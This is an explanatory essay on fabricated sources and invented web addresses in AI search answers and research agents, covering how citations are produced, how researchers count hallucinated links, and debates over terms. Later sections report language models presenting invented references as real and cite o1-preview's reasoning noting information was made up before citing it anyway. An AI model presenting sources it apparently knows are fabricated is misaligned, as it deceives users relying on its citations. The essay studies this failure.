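# Fabricated sources and nonexistent datasets in AI-generated search answers

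## How an AI search answer gets its sources

An AI search answer is a reply that a language model writes to a search query, usually with links to sources beside the sentences or in a list at the end. An ordinary search engine instead returns a ranked list of pages for the user to read. Most of the links in AI search answers open real pages, but some lead to an error page and never worked. Some answers also name a paper, dataset or archive file that never existed.

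AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's ordinary results, reach more than 2.5 billion users, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Google's conversational search, AI Mode, has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and the company has now combined the two into one search experience. Its separate chatbot app, Gemini, passed 1 billion monthly users in October, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. These are Google's own counts, and they overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once. A person can also presumably count as an AI Overviews user just because a summary appeared above the results. Surveys that ask about deliberate use find smaller numbers. In a Reuters Institute survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, 10% said they use AI chatbots for news each week, up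 from 7%, the University of Oxford reported in June 2026. News is only one kind of search, though, and by early 2025 nearly one in four Americans already said they had used AI in place of a search engine, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

### Memory and retrieval

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It does not look anything up as it does this, so whatever it can reproduce about a subject comes from its parameters. Researchers call this store of information parametric memory.

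Parametric memory holds regularities of text rather than pages stored under their addresses. Some regularities are strong enough for the model to reproduce a famous web address exactly. Others are only strong enough for it to produce the usual form of an address on a certain kind of site. The model generates both in the same way, token by token, and they look alike on the screen.

In retrieval, separate software runs a search before or while the model writes, fetches pages or documents, and adds text from them to the model's input alongside the question. The model predicts each token from this combined input, so it can report events that happened after its training ended. But it still draws on its parametric memory along with the fetched text, and the prose doesn't show which words came from which.

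Early research systems restricted where their sources could come from. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes one that retrieved only from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so it could not cite an invented page. OpenAI's WebGPT, built soon afterwards, browsed the open web but collected references only from pages it had visited, which also ruled out invented addresses. Commercial products give no such assurance and, according to Rao and colleagues, may write addresses from parametric memory (what the model learned in training) instead of from browsing.

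### One question, three systems

Suppose someone asks, "Is there a public dataset of fire hydrants in London?" A yes is easy to believe because cities publish lists of trees, bus stops and street lights. A model can easily write a fluent answer with a plausible title and link, whether or not the dataset exists.

A chatbot without search generates every part of a source from what its model learned in training. Suppose it names the London Fire Brigade as a dataset's publisher, gives the dataset a title, and adds a link to the London Datastore, the city's open-data site. The brigade and the Datastore are real, and both names appear often enough in ordinary writing for the model to get them right. The title is less certain. It may match a real page in the training text, or it may just be the sort of title such a dataset would have. The start of the link, which names the site, is probably correct.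 The model has learned least about the rest, which identifies one dataset among many, and the system has fetched no page to compare the link with.

A chatbot with a search tool may not use it for every question. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, explains that Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, or when the user asks for a search, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also lets the model choose in its newer developer interface, but the search model in its older one always retrieves information before answering. Google says that Gemini analyses the question and searches only if a search could improve the answer. The hydrant question concerns what particular organisations publish, so a search is likely. If the model doesn't search, any address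 in its reply comes from memory, as it would with a chatbot that has no search tool.

If a search runs, the model writes a query, such as "London fire hydrant locations open data", and the search service returns results. In Anthropic's system, each result includes the page's address, title, content and date of last update. The model may not receive all of this. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool have the model write a small program to filter the results first, and OpenAI lets developers set how much search text the model receives.

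The model then writes its answer, which can include sources obtained in several ways. The model may copy the name and address of a page in the search results. It may also copy them second-hand. For example, if an old forum post in the results mentions a hydrant map, the model may cite the map without the system having opened it, and the map may have been taken offline years ago. The model can also write a name or address from memory, even when its input includes fetched pages with real addresses. The reasons for this involve training and incentives as much as search.

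A deep research agent runs the same loop many times and then writes a long report with citations. OpenAI's tool logs searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions. Given the hydrant question, an agent might search the Datastore, open the fire brigade's list of publications, look for a volunteer mapping project, and change its query based on the results. When Rao and colleagues tested answers from 2025 models, Google's agent gave an average of 113 links per question and OpenAI's gave 41, compared with 3 to 24 for chatbots with search.

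A web address in such a report can come from a fetched page or from memory, just as in a single search answer. But by the time the agent writes the report, a page it opened early may be far back in the input or be recorded only in the agent's notes. Rao and colleagues suspect that some agents blend the patterns of several real addresses at this stage, though they had no access to the products' internals to confirm it.

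Search chatbots and agents have also become harder to tell apart. According to Anthropic, a single-fact question takes one to three searches and a comparison takes ten or more, all with the same tool. OpenAI recommends one model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for both ordinary search and research that takes several minutes, with a higher reasoning setting for the research. The number of steps a system took on a given question is therefore more useful to know than which kind of product it is.

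### Attached links and typed links

The software may have attached a link from its log of fetched pages, or the model may have written the link as ordinary text. A reader can't tell which happened just from knowing that the system searched.

Google's documentation gives an example of how sources are attached to an answer. A user asks who won the Euro 2024 football championship, and the model replies in two sentences. The reply comes with two annotations, separate from the text. One matches the first sentence (characters 0 to 56) to a page at Al Jazeera, and the other matches the second sentence to a page at UEFA, the European football association. An app that displays the answer uses these annotations to add the links.

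Anthropic's system appears to work similarly. The address, the title and a quotation of up to 150 characters arrive in separate fields. Anthropic does not bill for those fields as model output, which suggests that software rather than the model fills them in. Anthropic's *Citations* describes more of the mechanism for documents that a developer supplies. The software splits each plain-text document or PDF into sentences, the model emits a citation in a standard format, and the software converts it into the quoted passage and its location. The model could still cite the wrong sentence, but Anthropic states that the feature will not return a citation to a document or location that the developer did not provide.

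The model itself writes a typed link in markdown, a simple notation that puts the visible words in square brackets and the address in round brackets, and the chat window makes the link clickable. The model predicts the address token by token, as it does the rest of the answer. It can copy the right address if that address is in the input, but it can also write an address when the right one is missing.

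Some products provide both an automatically collected list of sources and links inserted by the model. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, describes both in its *Citations* documentation. The software collects the full list from successful tool runs, while the model inserts the links into its text. The list is the better evidence that a page exists, but it is poor evidence that the answer relies on that page, because it includes pages the agent examined and found irrelevant. OpenAI also offers developers a complete list of the addresses consulted, and notes that it is often longer than the list of citations.

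Only a link that the model types itself can be invented. A link that the software attaches comes from a search result or a page the software handled, but it may no longer open, or the page may not contain the claim. A search index can keep an entry for a page that has since disappeared, and OpenAI lets developers restrict its search tool to stored results, with no live access. Rao and colleagues collected one set of links from the text of the answers and another from the providers' search records, and some links in both sets failed to open. A dead link from the search records probably means the index was outdated, while a dead link from the text may mean the page never existed.

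Attachment also covers only links. Suppose the hydrant answer reads "the London Fire Brigade publishes a hydrant location file, updated each quarter", with an attached link to the brigade's home page. The link is valid, but the file may not exist, because the model generated its name along with the rest of the prose. For datasets and archive records, whether the name is real matters more than whether the link is, since the name is often all a reader has to find the source.

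The reader usually can't see any of this. OpenAI requires developers to show inline citations as prominent, clickable links, but a link the model typed itself can also be clickable, and one answer can contain both kinds.

### URLs, DOIs, accession numbers and the Wayback Machine

A URL (uniform resource locator) is a web address. It contains the name of a site, followed by the path to a page or file on that site. Anybody can make up a path, and the server usually responds to a wrong one with an error, most often 404 ("not found"). The error means only that the server currently has no page at that address.

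Scholarly works often have a DOI, or digital object identifier, a permanent code for a paper, book or dataset. The publisher registers the code together with the work's current URL and updates the record if the page moves. A central website forwards readers from the code to the page. A made-up DOI is easy to catch if nobody has registered it, because the link fails. But a made-up DOI can also happen to belong to another work, and then the link opens, so readers also need to check that the title matches.

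Archives, museums and scientific databases label their holdings with catalogue numbers or with accession numbers, which record an item's formal entry into a collection. Each number identifies an item only within one institution's catalogue, and no central website redirects readers to the item. Where part of the catalogue exists only on paper, checking a number may require writing to an archivist. These numbers can mislead just as DOIs can. Rao and colleagues describe an early case in which ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic. None of the five titles existed, but their catalogue numbers in PubMed, the main American index of medical papers, were real and belonged to unrelated articles.

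The Wayback Machine can help researchers tell whether a URL that no longer opens ever led to a real page. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, runs it and has saved dated copies of web pages since 1996. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of the web pages from 2013 to 2023 are gone. If the archive holds a copy of a dead address, the page once existed and the URL is stale. If it holds none, Rao and colleagues class the URL as hallucinated. This rule can be wrong because the archive's coverage is incomplete and uneven. A hydrant file that a London borough posted for a few months and then took down might have left no copy, in which case the rule would class its address as hallucinated.

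## What counts as a fabricated source, and when it is a hallucination

A fabricated source is a page, paper, dataset or record that a system cites as real but that does not exist at the time. The claim it is cited for may still be true. The source still counts as fabricated if somebody later registers the invented web address and puts a page there.

Most citation errors involve real sources rather than fabricated ones. A stale link once led to a real page. A citation can name a real paper but get the year, volume or co-authors wrong. It can also credit a real work to the wrong publisher, such as a website that copied a newspaper's article. In an unsupported citation, the source is real and correctly described but contains nothing that backs the claim. Rao and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied whether a source supports a claim, although whether the source exists is the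 logically prior question.

These errors differ in how easily a reader can detect or correct them. An archive may hold a copy of the stale page, and a search for the title will find the paper with the wrong year. Anyone who opens the page behind an unsupported citation can see that the claim isn't there. A wrong publisher causes the reader little trouble if the title is right, though the real publisher loses the credit and the visit. The same mistake is more serious for a dataset with no distinctive title, because the publisher's name may be the reader's only lead. A fabricated source can't be found, but a failed search doesn't prove that a source is fabricated, because the reader may have looked in the wrong place.

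### When wrong details add up to a paper that does not exist

A citation with one wrong digit still refers to a real paper, but a researcher has to decide when a citation has so many errors that it no longer refers to one. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) used the title to decide whether a paper existed; a matching author or journal was not enough. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and checked all 100 records by hand in Google Scholar. A record scored 2 if it was completely correct, 1 if the paper existed but some details were wrong, and 0 if the paper did not exist. Nineteen records scored 0.

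One record that scored 1 has the right title ("Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention"), first author and year. But it lists five authors instead of eight, and most of the co-authors' names are wrong. A reader who searches for the title still finds the paper.

Niimi also describes a reference that fails completely. The request was for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. GPT-4.1 produced a 2010 article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, in volume 12, issue 1, of the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, pages 1 to 10. (CLV is customer lifetime value.) No such article exists, but most of its parts have a traceable origin:

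- **Authors.** Chitturi and Raghunathan are the surnames of two real co-authors of a 2007 article on how emotions affect product preferences. The initials are wrong for both. Niimi does not trace the other two names.
- **Title.** The words "RFM and CLV: Using" open the title of a real 2005 article by Fader, Hardie and Lee, which continues "iso-value curves for customer base analysis".
- **Journal.** It is real. In 2008 it carried an article on Web 2.0 in its ninth volume.
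- **Numbers.** Niimi calls them fictitious, and no article of this name occupies those pages. They are well chosen all the same. A journal that reached volume 9 in 2008 and published one volume a year would reach volume 12 around 2010 or 2011.

The citation is not a reference to the Fader article with nearly everything wrong. The title test rules that out, and I think a better reason is that the details don't match any single work. The author names match an article about emotions, the first half of the title matches a different article, and the journal matches neither. A citation refers to a real work when most of its details match that work and the rest look like slips.

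A citation that names a real journal can still be fabricated. In a 2023 study summarised by Rao and colleagues, Walters and Wilder found that ChatGPT's fabricated citations always paired a real journal with a nonexistent article. In the same study, 18% of GPT-4's citations were entirely fabricated, and 24% of the rest had substantive errors such as a wrong volume or page number. A definition of "hallucinated references" that included both would raise the rate from 18% to about 38%.

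Some researchers do count both. Rao and colleagues describe a study in which Ansari sorted 100 "fabricated citations" from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Sixty-six were total fabrications and 27 were "partial attribute corruption", many of which would presumably score 1 on Niimi's scale. Four were "identifier hijacking", presumably citations that carry another work's identifier. Rao and colleagues claim that checking web addresses would catch every kind, because each produces a nonexistent or invalid address. That seems wrong for hijacked identifiers, because the link opens somebody else's paper, as with the PubMed numbers that ChatGPT attached to invented medical articles.

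### A rule for dead links, and which way it errs

For web addresses Rao and colleagues turn the Wayback Machine test into a subtraction. They count the non-resolving links, which return an error or fail to connect, and take away the stale ones:

hallucinated URLs = non-resolving URLs − stale URLs

They call the result a conservative lower bound, meaning the true number of invented addresses is at least as high. But the archive has gaps, so some real pages were counted as hallucinated, which makes the count too high.

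The paper is inconsistent about how missing copies affect its estimate of hallucinated URLs. They lead to an overcount, as one footnote notes, but the same footnote lists this among the reasons for calling the estimate a lower bound. According to the methods section, incomplete coverage can make hallucinated URLs look stale. This is wrong, because a missing copy can't make a URL look as if it has one. According to an appendix, errors can occur in both directions but on balance lead to an undercount.

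That conclusion rests on an audit of 600 links that the team's checking tool could not classify. In a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked, and 11% were dead. The count therefore left out some dead links, which supports a lower bound on *dead* links but cannot be used to estimate how many real pages the archive missed. The team also left out links that returned a 403 code, which usually means that the site blocks automated visitors. In the audit, 99.7% of those were not dead, so leaving them out can have hidden very few invented addresses.

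A little arithmetic shows how much the missing copies could matter. Let coverage be the share of real but dead pages that the archive holds. If the archive never holds a copy of an address that didn't exist, then:

invented = dead − (archived ÷ coverage)

Rao and colleagues' rule treats archive coverage as 100%. Of every 1,000 links in reports by OpenAI's deep research agent, about 101 were dead and 66 of those had an archived copy, so the rule counts the other 35 as hallucinated. At 90% coverage, the number of invented links falls to about 28, and at 80% to about 18. At 65% it reaches zero, because all 35 could be real pages that nobody archived. Google's agent had 185 dead links per 1,000, and only 52 of those had archived copies. Coverage would have to be as low as 28% for all of its dead links to be real pages. Rao and colleagues didn't measure coverage for pages of this sort, and pages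 that search engines return are probably archived better than average. Still, the evidence that Google's agent invented addresses is much stronger than the evidence that OpenAI's did.

Other errors lower the count. The Wayback Machine sometimes saves a "not found" page from a site that returns no error code, or a redirect that the site applies to every address. An invented address can then be mistaken for a stale one. More importantly, the rule applies only to links that fail, so an invented address that redirects to the site's home page counts as live.

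Connection errors are a second source of overcounting. According to the paper, its main procedure treated them as dead links, but in the audit about half of the links with connection errors belonged to working sites. Because there are errors in both directions and their sizes were not measured, "approximate", the word used in the paper's appendix, is a better description than "lower bound".

### Hard cases

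Suppose a model guesses a web address from a site's usual pattern, and the page happens to exist and contain what the answer needs. The source is not fabricated, and the link counts as live under the rule above, but the same method could produce a dead link on the next question. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination research, uses the term "procedural hallucination" for a response in which every statement is correct but the model reached it by flawed reasoning or without a proper basis in its training data. That description fits the guessed link. The survey's formula is stricter and requires that no item of the training data support any statement in the response. Taken literally, it would exclude an answer that had one well-supported sentence next to the guessed link. The looser wording is more useful here because it covers links that work only by luck, which a link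 checker cannot distinguish from properly sourced ones.

The next case is a real paper with an invented finding. In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. According to his article *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026), the summary credited the paper with proving that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of poetry workshops on environmental change, held with two community groups in Manchester and Bristol. It does not mention memory or the 27% figure. The summary also dated the paper to 2019 instead of 2018.

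Here the source exists, so this is an unsupported citation with the wrong year. It may be harder to catch than a fabricated source, because a reader who looks up the paper will find it and may stop there. Illingworth noticed only because the paper was his. He says references to nonexistent papers have "pretty much stopped" for him, and his usual problem is now overstated summaries of real ones. That is one person's experience, but if it is typical, a count of fabricated sources will miss a growing share of citation errors.

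Suppose a web page lists a paper that doesn't exist, and a search system fetches the page and copies the reference exactly. This is plausible, since invented references have appeared in published conference papers. The source is fabricated by the definition at the start of this section, because it never existed and the answer presents it as real. The definition deliberately applies even though the search system's model didn't invent the paper, because the reader is given a nonexistent source either way. Anyone trying to fix the system, however, needs to know where the reference came from. In this case, checking it against a catalogue of real papers would help, but copying it more accurately would not.

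A chatbot may also label a dataset fictional, for example when a teacher asks for a made-up table of London hydrants to practise on. This is not a fabricated source, because the chatbot doesn't present the data as real. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, say that, in general, anyone extracting claims from an answer should preserve how firmly the answer asserted them, because "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, separate hallucination from creativity, which they describe as deliberate and goal-driven, though they accept a grey zone between the two.

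However, the label has to come with the dataset. If the chatbot first presents the table as the fire brigade's own and calls it fictional only when the user objects, the first answer still contained a fabricated source. A label in one message is also easily lost when someone copies the table into a report.

### False about the world, or unfaithful to the input

Whether these cases are hallucinations depends on what the output is supposed to match. According to Liu and colleagues, the term entered this field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. Researchers studying automatic summarization then used it for any passage that the input document didn't support, even a true one. As people began asking models questions without supplying a document, "hallucination" came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong.

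One common classification keeps both meanings of "hallucination" by dividing hallucinations into two types. A factuality hallucination departs from facts about the world. Alansari and Luqman's examples are giving the wrong capital for Saudi Arabia, which contradicts a known fact, and claiming that a Sarah Collins travelled to Mars in 2022, which is a fabrication. Rao and colleagues classify invented web addresses as factual fabrication. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the answer's own logic. If a user asks for an Arabic translation of a sentence about ocean plastic, an English remark about ocean plastic is unfaithful even if it is true.

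The other common division is between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, and its meaning has shifted. In the older usage, which Alansari and Luqman follow, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text, while an extrinsic one adds something the text neither confirms nor refutes. Their example of an extrinsic hallucination is a correct answer about the author of *Pride and Prejudice* with an added clause, which may well be true, about a manuscript completed in 1797.

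In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) keep "intrinsic" for a conflict with the input but redefine "extrinsic" as a conflict with the *training data*. They also don't count factual error in itself as hallucination. If a model's training ended in September 2023 and it gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination. If a supplied document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and the model answers "Paris", the answer is true but still an intrinsic hallucination. If the model describes a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, that is an extrinsic hallucination.

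This version is hard to apply to commercial products because outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they usually can't tell whether a false statement had support in it. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their tests by asking about things that don't exist. The method works for an invented bookshop, and would work for an invented paper, as long as the invention doesn't already appear on the web.

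The table applies both divisions to the hard cases, using Bang and colleagues' sense of intrinsic and extrinsic.

| Case | Fabricated source? | False about the world? | Unfaithful to the input? | Intrinsic or extrinsic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented marketing reference | Yes | Yes | No document to depart from | Extrinsic |
| Guessed address that works | No | No | It adds to the input without contradicting it | Extrinsic if no training text supports it |
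| Real paper, invented finding | No | Yes | Yes, if the input included the paper | Intrinsic with the paper in the input, otherwise extrinsic |
| Fake reference copied from a page | Yes | Yes | No | Neither |
| Dataset labelled fictional | No | No | No, if the user asked for one | Neither |
| Link to a real scam site | No | Only if the answer vouches for it | No, if a search returned it | Neither |

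If a model copies a fake reference exactly from a page it fetched, the result is a factual error rather than a hallucination on Bang and colleagues' account, because it matches the page. Rao and colleagues' rule classes the same reference as hallucinated if it includes a web address that never worked, because the link is dead and has no archived copy.

A link to a scam site can fit none of the categories. The site exists, the link opens, and the search may have returned it. An answer that only lists the site among places to buy concert tickets may contain no false statements. If the answer calls it the venue's official shop, that statement is false, but it may still faithfully copy what the scammers wrote on their page. A developer who measured only hallucination could therefore report a perfect score for a product that sent people to scam sites.

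Liu and colleagues try to cover these usages with one definition. An evaluator first specifies a reference world (what counts as true), a view (the part of that world the model has access to) and a conflict policy (which source prevails when sources disagree). Each claim in the answer is true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Their opening example is a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. If a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, its reply contradicts the passage but is correct about the real world.

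A citation fits this scheme well because it implies that the source exists. For the copied fake, that implication is true if the reference world is the fetched pages and false if it is the real world. The real world seems clearly the right choice for a search product, because people use the links to find things, and a paper mentioned on a web page but never written is useless to them. Liu and colleagues leave the choice to evaluators but require them to declare it, so that two hallucination rates based on different choices don't look comparable.

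### Hallucination, confabulation, bullshit or deception

The argument over the word "hallucination" is partly about usage and partly about what happens in the model. The case for keeping the word is mostly practical. Liu and colleagues assume that it is too entrenched to realistically ban or replace, and that anyone can make it exact by stating the reference world. If both assumptions hold, a new word would have drawbacks and little benefit.

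People usually object to "hallucination" as a metaphor. In psychology, as Alansari and Luqman explain, a hallucination is a false perception, often indistinguishable from reality to the person who has it. A language model that writes a reference from memory isn't perceiving anything. It also produces false references by the same normal process as true ones, predicting them token by token. These points count against the metaphor, but I don't think they count for much against the technical term, since few people expect a computer virus to be biological. A stronger objection is that people rarely apply the remedy in the second premise and still quote hallucination rates without stating what they measured against.

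In its guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards agency NIST defines "confabulation" as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The term also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts earlier statements. The guidance specifically mentions confabulated citations that purport to justify an answer.

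The argument for "confabulation" is roughly that a term for this error should describe the production of content, not a failure of perception. In psychology, confabulation means filling gaps in memory with false but plausible material, without intending to deceive, and an invented reference also fills a gap with plausible material. It seems right to me that the term should describe the production of content, but "confabulation" still compares the machine to a person. A footnote in NIST's guidance records a complaint from commenters that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. "Confabulation" is open to the same complaint because it describes something that happens to people with memory disorders.

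The term "confabulation" doesn't narrow the concept either. NIST treats "hallucination" as a colloquial name for the same thing, and its definition covers the copied fake and Illingworth's 27% as well as the invented marketing reference. HITRUST, which sets security requirements, tries to separate the two words. It targets confabulation because it considers this almost always undesired, whereas it sees hallucination as often a feature of systems that involve chance. HITRUST cites NIST in support, but it quotes the footnote about human characteristics, which makes a different point.

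Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued in 2024 that the right word is "bullshit". They use it in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar cares about the truth enough to hide it and a bullshitter doesn't care either way. Their main argument has three steps:

1. Speech produced with indifference to its truth is bullshit. It is "soft" if the speaker has no intention to mislead anyone about what they are up to, and "hard" if they do.
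2. Developers design a language model to produce likely and convincing text, and not to represent how things are.
3. Either the model has no intentions, in which case it doesn't intend to convey truths, or it has the intentions that its design gives it, and those are to be convincing. Both ways it is indifferent to truth.

Its output is therefore at least soft bullshit. They suggest, more tentatively, that it may be hard bullshit, because the system's function is to pass for a speaker with its own beliefs.

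Critics have objected to the use of Frankfurt's concept in the first and third steps. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* stresses that Frankfurt's project was moral, and *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects to applying his category to a language model at all. Indifference to truth is a fault in someone who could have cared, but a rock doesn't care about truth either, and no one calls it a bullshitter. Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipate this objection and reply that rocks, unlike chatbots, don't produce meaningful sentences that look like assertions. Their reply explains why the question arises for chatbots, but it doesn't show that lacking all attitudes amounts to having the attitude Frankfurt condemned.

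Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the case has implausible implications and draws on philosophical accounts of what it means for an artefact to have a function. This bears on the second step, which later developments have weakened most. The Glasgow authors wrote that connecting models to real sources had not worked very well, but Liu and colleagues report that retrieval substantially reduces hallucination. Developers who add search and software-attached links are plainly designing for accuracy, among other things. Routledge also objects on practical grounds, presenting evidence that the rhetoric of bullshit is counterproductive in education.

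Calling AI output "bullshit" raises a simpler problem for citations. If indifference to the truth makes output bullshit, then a correct reference is bullshit too, so the word can't be used to separate real papers from invented ones. The word is useful when a guessed address happens to work, because it describes exactly what is wrong. The address would have been produced the same way if the page hadn't existed.

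"Deception" is the most serious charge and needs the most evidence. In the weak sense, a fabricated source deceives anyone who believes it, which is all that NIST's phrase about users who "may be misled or deceived" requires. The strong sense has two separate premises, that the model in some way represents the source as nonexistent and that it cites the source anyway to make the user believe in it.

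There is some indirect evidence on whether a model knows that a paper it cites is fake. Rao and colleagues describe experiments by Agrawal and others, who repeatedly asked models who wrote particular papers. The models answered accurately for real papers but inconsistently for papers they had invented. Rao and colleagues infer that the model contains enough information to avoid the error but doesn't use it when writing. This doesn't establish that the model knows the paper is fake, since even a person who guesses differently each time may not notice that they are guessing.

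Better evidence could come from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If a model wrote in those steps that it could find no such paper and then cited the paper anyway, the citation would be hard to explain as an innocent error. OpenAI reported cases of roughly this kind in its 2024 safety report on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. In a small share of conversations, the written reasoning indicated that the model was aware the information was made up, most often when a user had asked for references that it couldn't check without web search. These cases support the first premise fairly well, though the written reasoning is itself model output and may not reflect what produced the answer.

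The second premise is still open. A model trained to fulfil requests might supply references because the user asked for them, without aiming to influence what the user believes. Intent would be more plausible if the model then defended the citation or hid what its reasoning had acknowledged. "Deception" may therefore be the right word for particular answers that have a reasoning trace, but using it for invented sources in general assumes an intent that can't be checked in most cases.

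Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for a wrong picture of the world and to exclude what they call incentive errors, in which a model may know that it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. Yet their formal definition depends only on whether the output contains a false claim. If a model marks a reference as invented in its reasoning trace but still includes it in the output, the reference is a hallucination under the formal definition but an incentive error according to the surrounding discussion. Evaluators of commercial products usually see only the output, so they will end up using the formal definition.

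Commenters complained to NIST about "fabrication" as a description of what a machine does. The term "fabricated source" avoids most of this problem because it describes the source, and deciding whether a source existed requires no theory of the model's mind.

### How an incident register classes these errors

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. One entry, *AI Search Engines Fabricate News Citations, Undermining Publishers*, covers the Tow Center's study of how eight AI search tools and chatbots cite news. The monitor labels it an incident, where harm has happened, rather than a hazard, where harm could happen. The stated reasons are that the systems gave incorrect or fabricated information in most cases, that this can mislead users, and that it thereby harms communities. The entry attributes the harm to the systems'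 "use and malfunction (hallucination, fabrication)". It lists economic, reputational and public-interest harm, with business as the only affected stakeholder.

The summary and the reasoning are marked as AI-generated, and the OECD warns against reporting them as its official view. The reasoning for "incident" is also weak. Researchers asked the tools test questions, so the wrong answers show that users *could* be misled, which sounds like a hazard. A better argument for "incident" would be that publishers lose credit and traffic, according to the entry, which would also fit the listed stakeholder.

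The labels are too coarse for counting fabricated sources. "Hallucination, fabrication" puts broken links, misquotations and uncredited copying in one entry, with no field to record whether the cited page ever existed. NIST's guidance also suggests grouping confabulation with technical risks, which come from malfunction. A search tool that accurately repeats a scammer's phone number hasn't malfunctioned in that sense, so someone searching a register for hallucinations would probably not find the case.

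## Why models invent sources, with and without web search

### What a model learns about a reference

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web, and all gave the wrong title and year. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles, one from Harvard in 2005 and the other from MIT in 2007. Yet each answer looked plausible, with a machine learning topic, a leading university and a reasonable date.

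A model's training text contains far more examples of how references are formatted than of any one reference's details. Every reference list follows one of a few formats, but a particular paper's page numbers appear only in texts that print them, and for a rarely cited paper there may be only a handful. When the model reaches the page numbers, it still has to predict a next token, so it predicts what usually follows in similar references. A reference to a little-known work can therefore be a mixture of likely parts, like the invented marketing article with surnames, title words and a journal from separate real papers.

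Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random errors of a plausible kind. A language model can take the test if the examiner counts a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. They then prove that:

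error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements it classifies as valid and how often those statements occur in real text. Standard training pushes δ towards zero, and V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for every right one. If a model can do no better than chance on the test, its error rate on the test is one half, so almost every statement of that kind it writes will be wrong.

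Spelling follows patterns, so a model can do well on the test for spelling. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the paper derives a simpler rule. The model can be expected to hallucinate on at least roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model would be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if many facts in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and people will ask about those too.

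The end of a web address is often arbitrary, although some sites build it from the page's title, which gives the model a pattern to follow. Page ranges and catalogue numbers have less of a pattern, so if this account is right, models should get them wrong more often than the name of a site or journal.

The proof covers models that have been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text, so it doesn't show that finished products have to hallucinate. In the paper's counterexample, a program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make an error.

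### Citation counts and accuracy

Outsiders usually can't count how often a paper appears in a model's training text. Niimi used the paper's citation count as a substitute and compared it with the accuracy of the 100 GPT-4.1 references described in the previous section. Niimi also analysed the same 100 records in more detail in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), so the two papers report one experiment.

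The prompt asked for five recent papers on each topic, in a fixed data format with no explanation. The model could leave an uncertain field blank, but it had no way to indicate that it could not list five real papers. Niimi acknowledges that this encourages the model to invent papers.

Niimi first divided the records at the median of 818 citations. On the scale from 0 (no such paper) to 2 (completely correct), the more-cited half averaged 1.245 and the less-cited half 0.725. This gap may be largely circular. The comparison includes all 100 records, and nonexistent papers have no citations, so they presumably fell into the lower half. The averages imply that the lower half had 51 records with 37 points between them. If it contained all 19 nonexistent papers, the other 32 averaged about 1.16, which is close to the upper half's score. (The longer paper counts 17 nonexistent papers, which would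 make the average 1.09.)

The 81 records that Niimi matched to real papers give better evidence. Niimi used software to score how similar each generated record was to the real one, where 1 meant a near-perfect match. The score rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2 to the score.

Niimi also identifies two thresholds. At around 90 citations, the model begins to move from composing a record to recalling it. Above 1,248, it supposedly recalls records almost word for word. But 1,248 is just the lowest citation count among the near-perfect records, and the model made serious errors on some papers with many more citations. GPT-4.1 got the year, journal and page numbers wrong for the original paper on retrieval-augmented generation, which had 12,218 citations. The citation counts also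 date from October 2025, while the model's training data ended in June 2024, so they include citations the model could not have seen.

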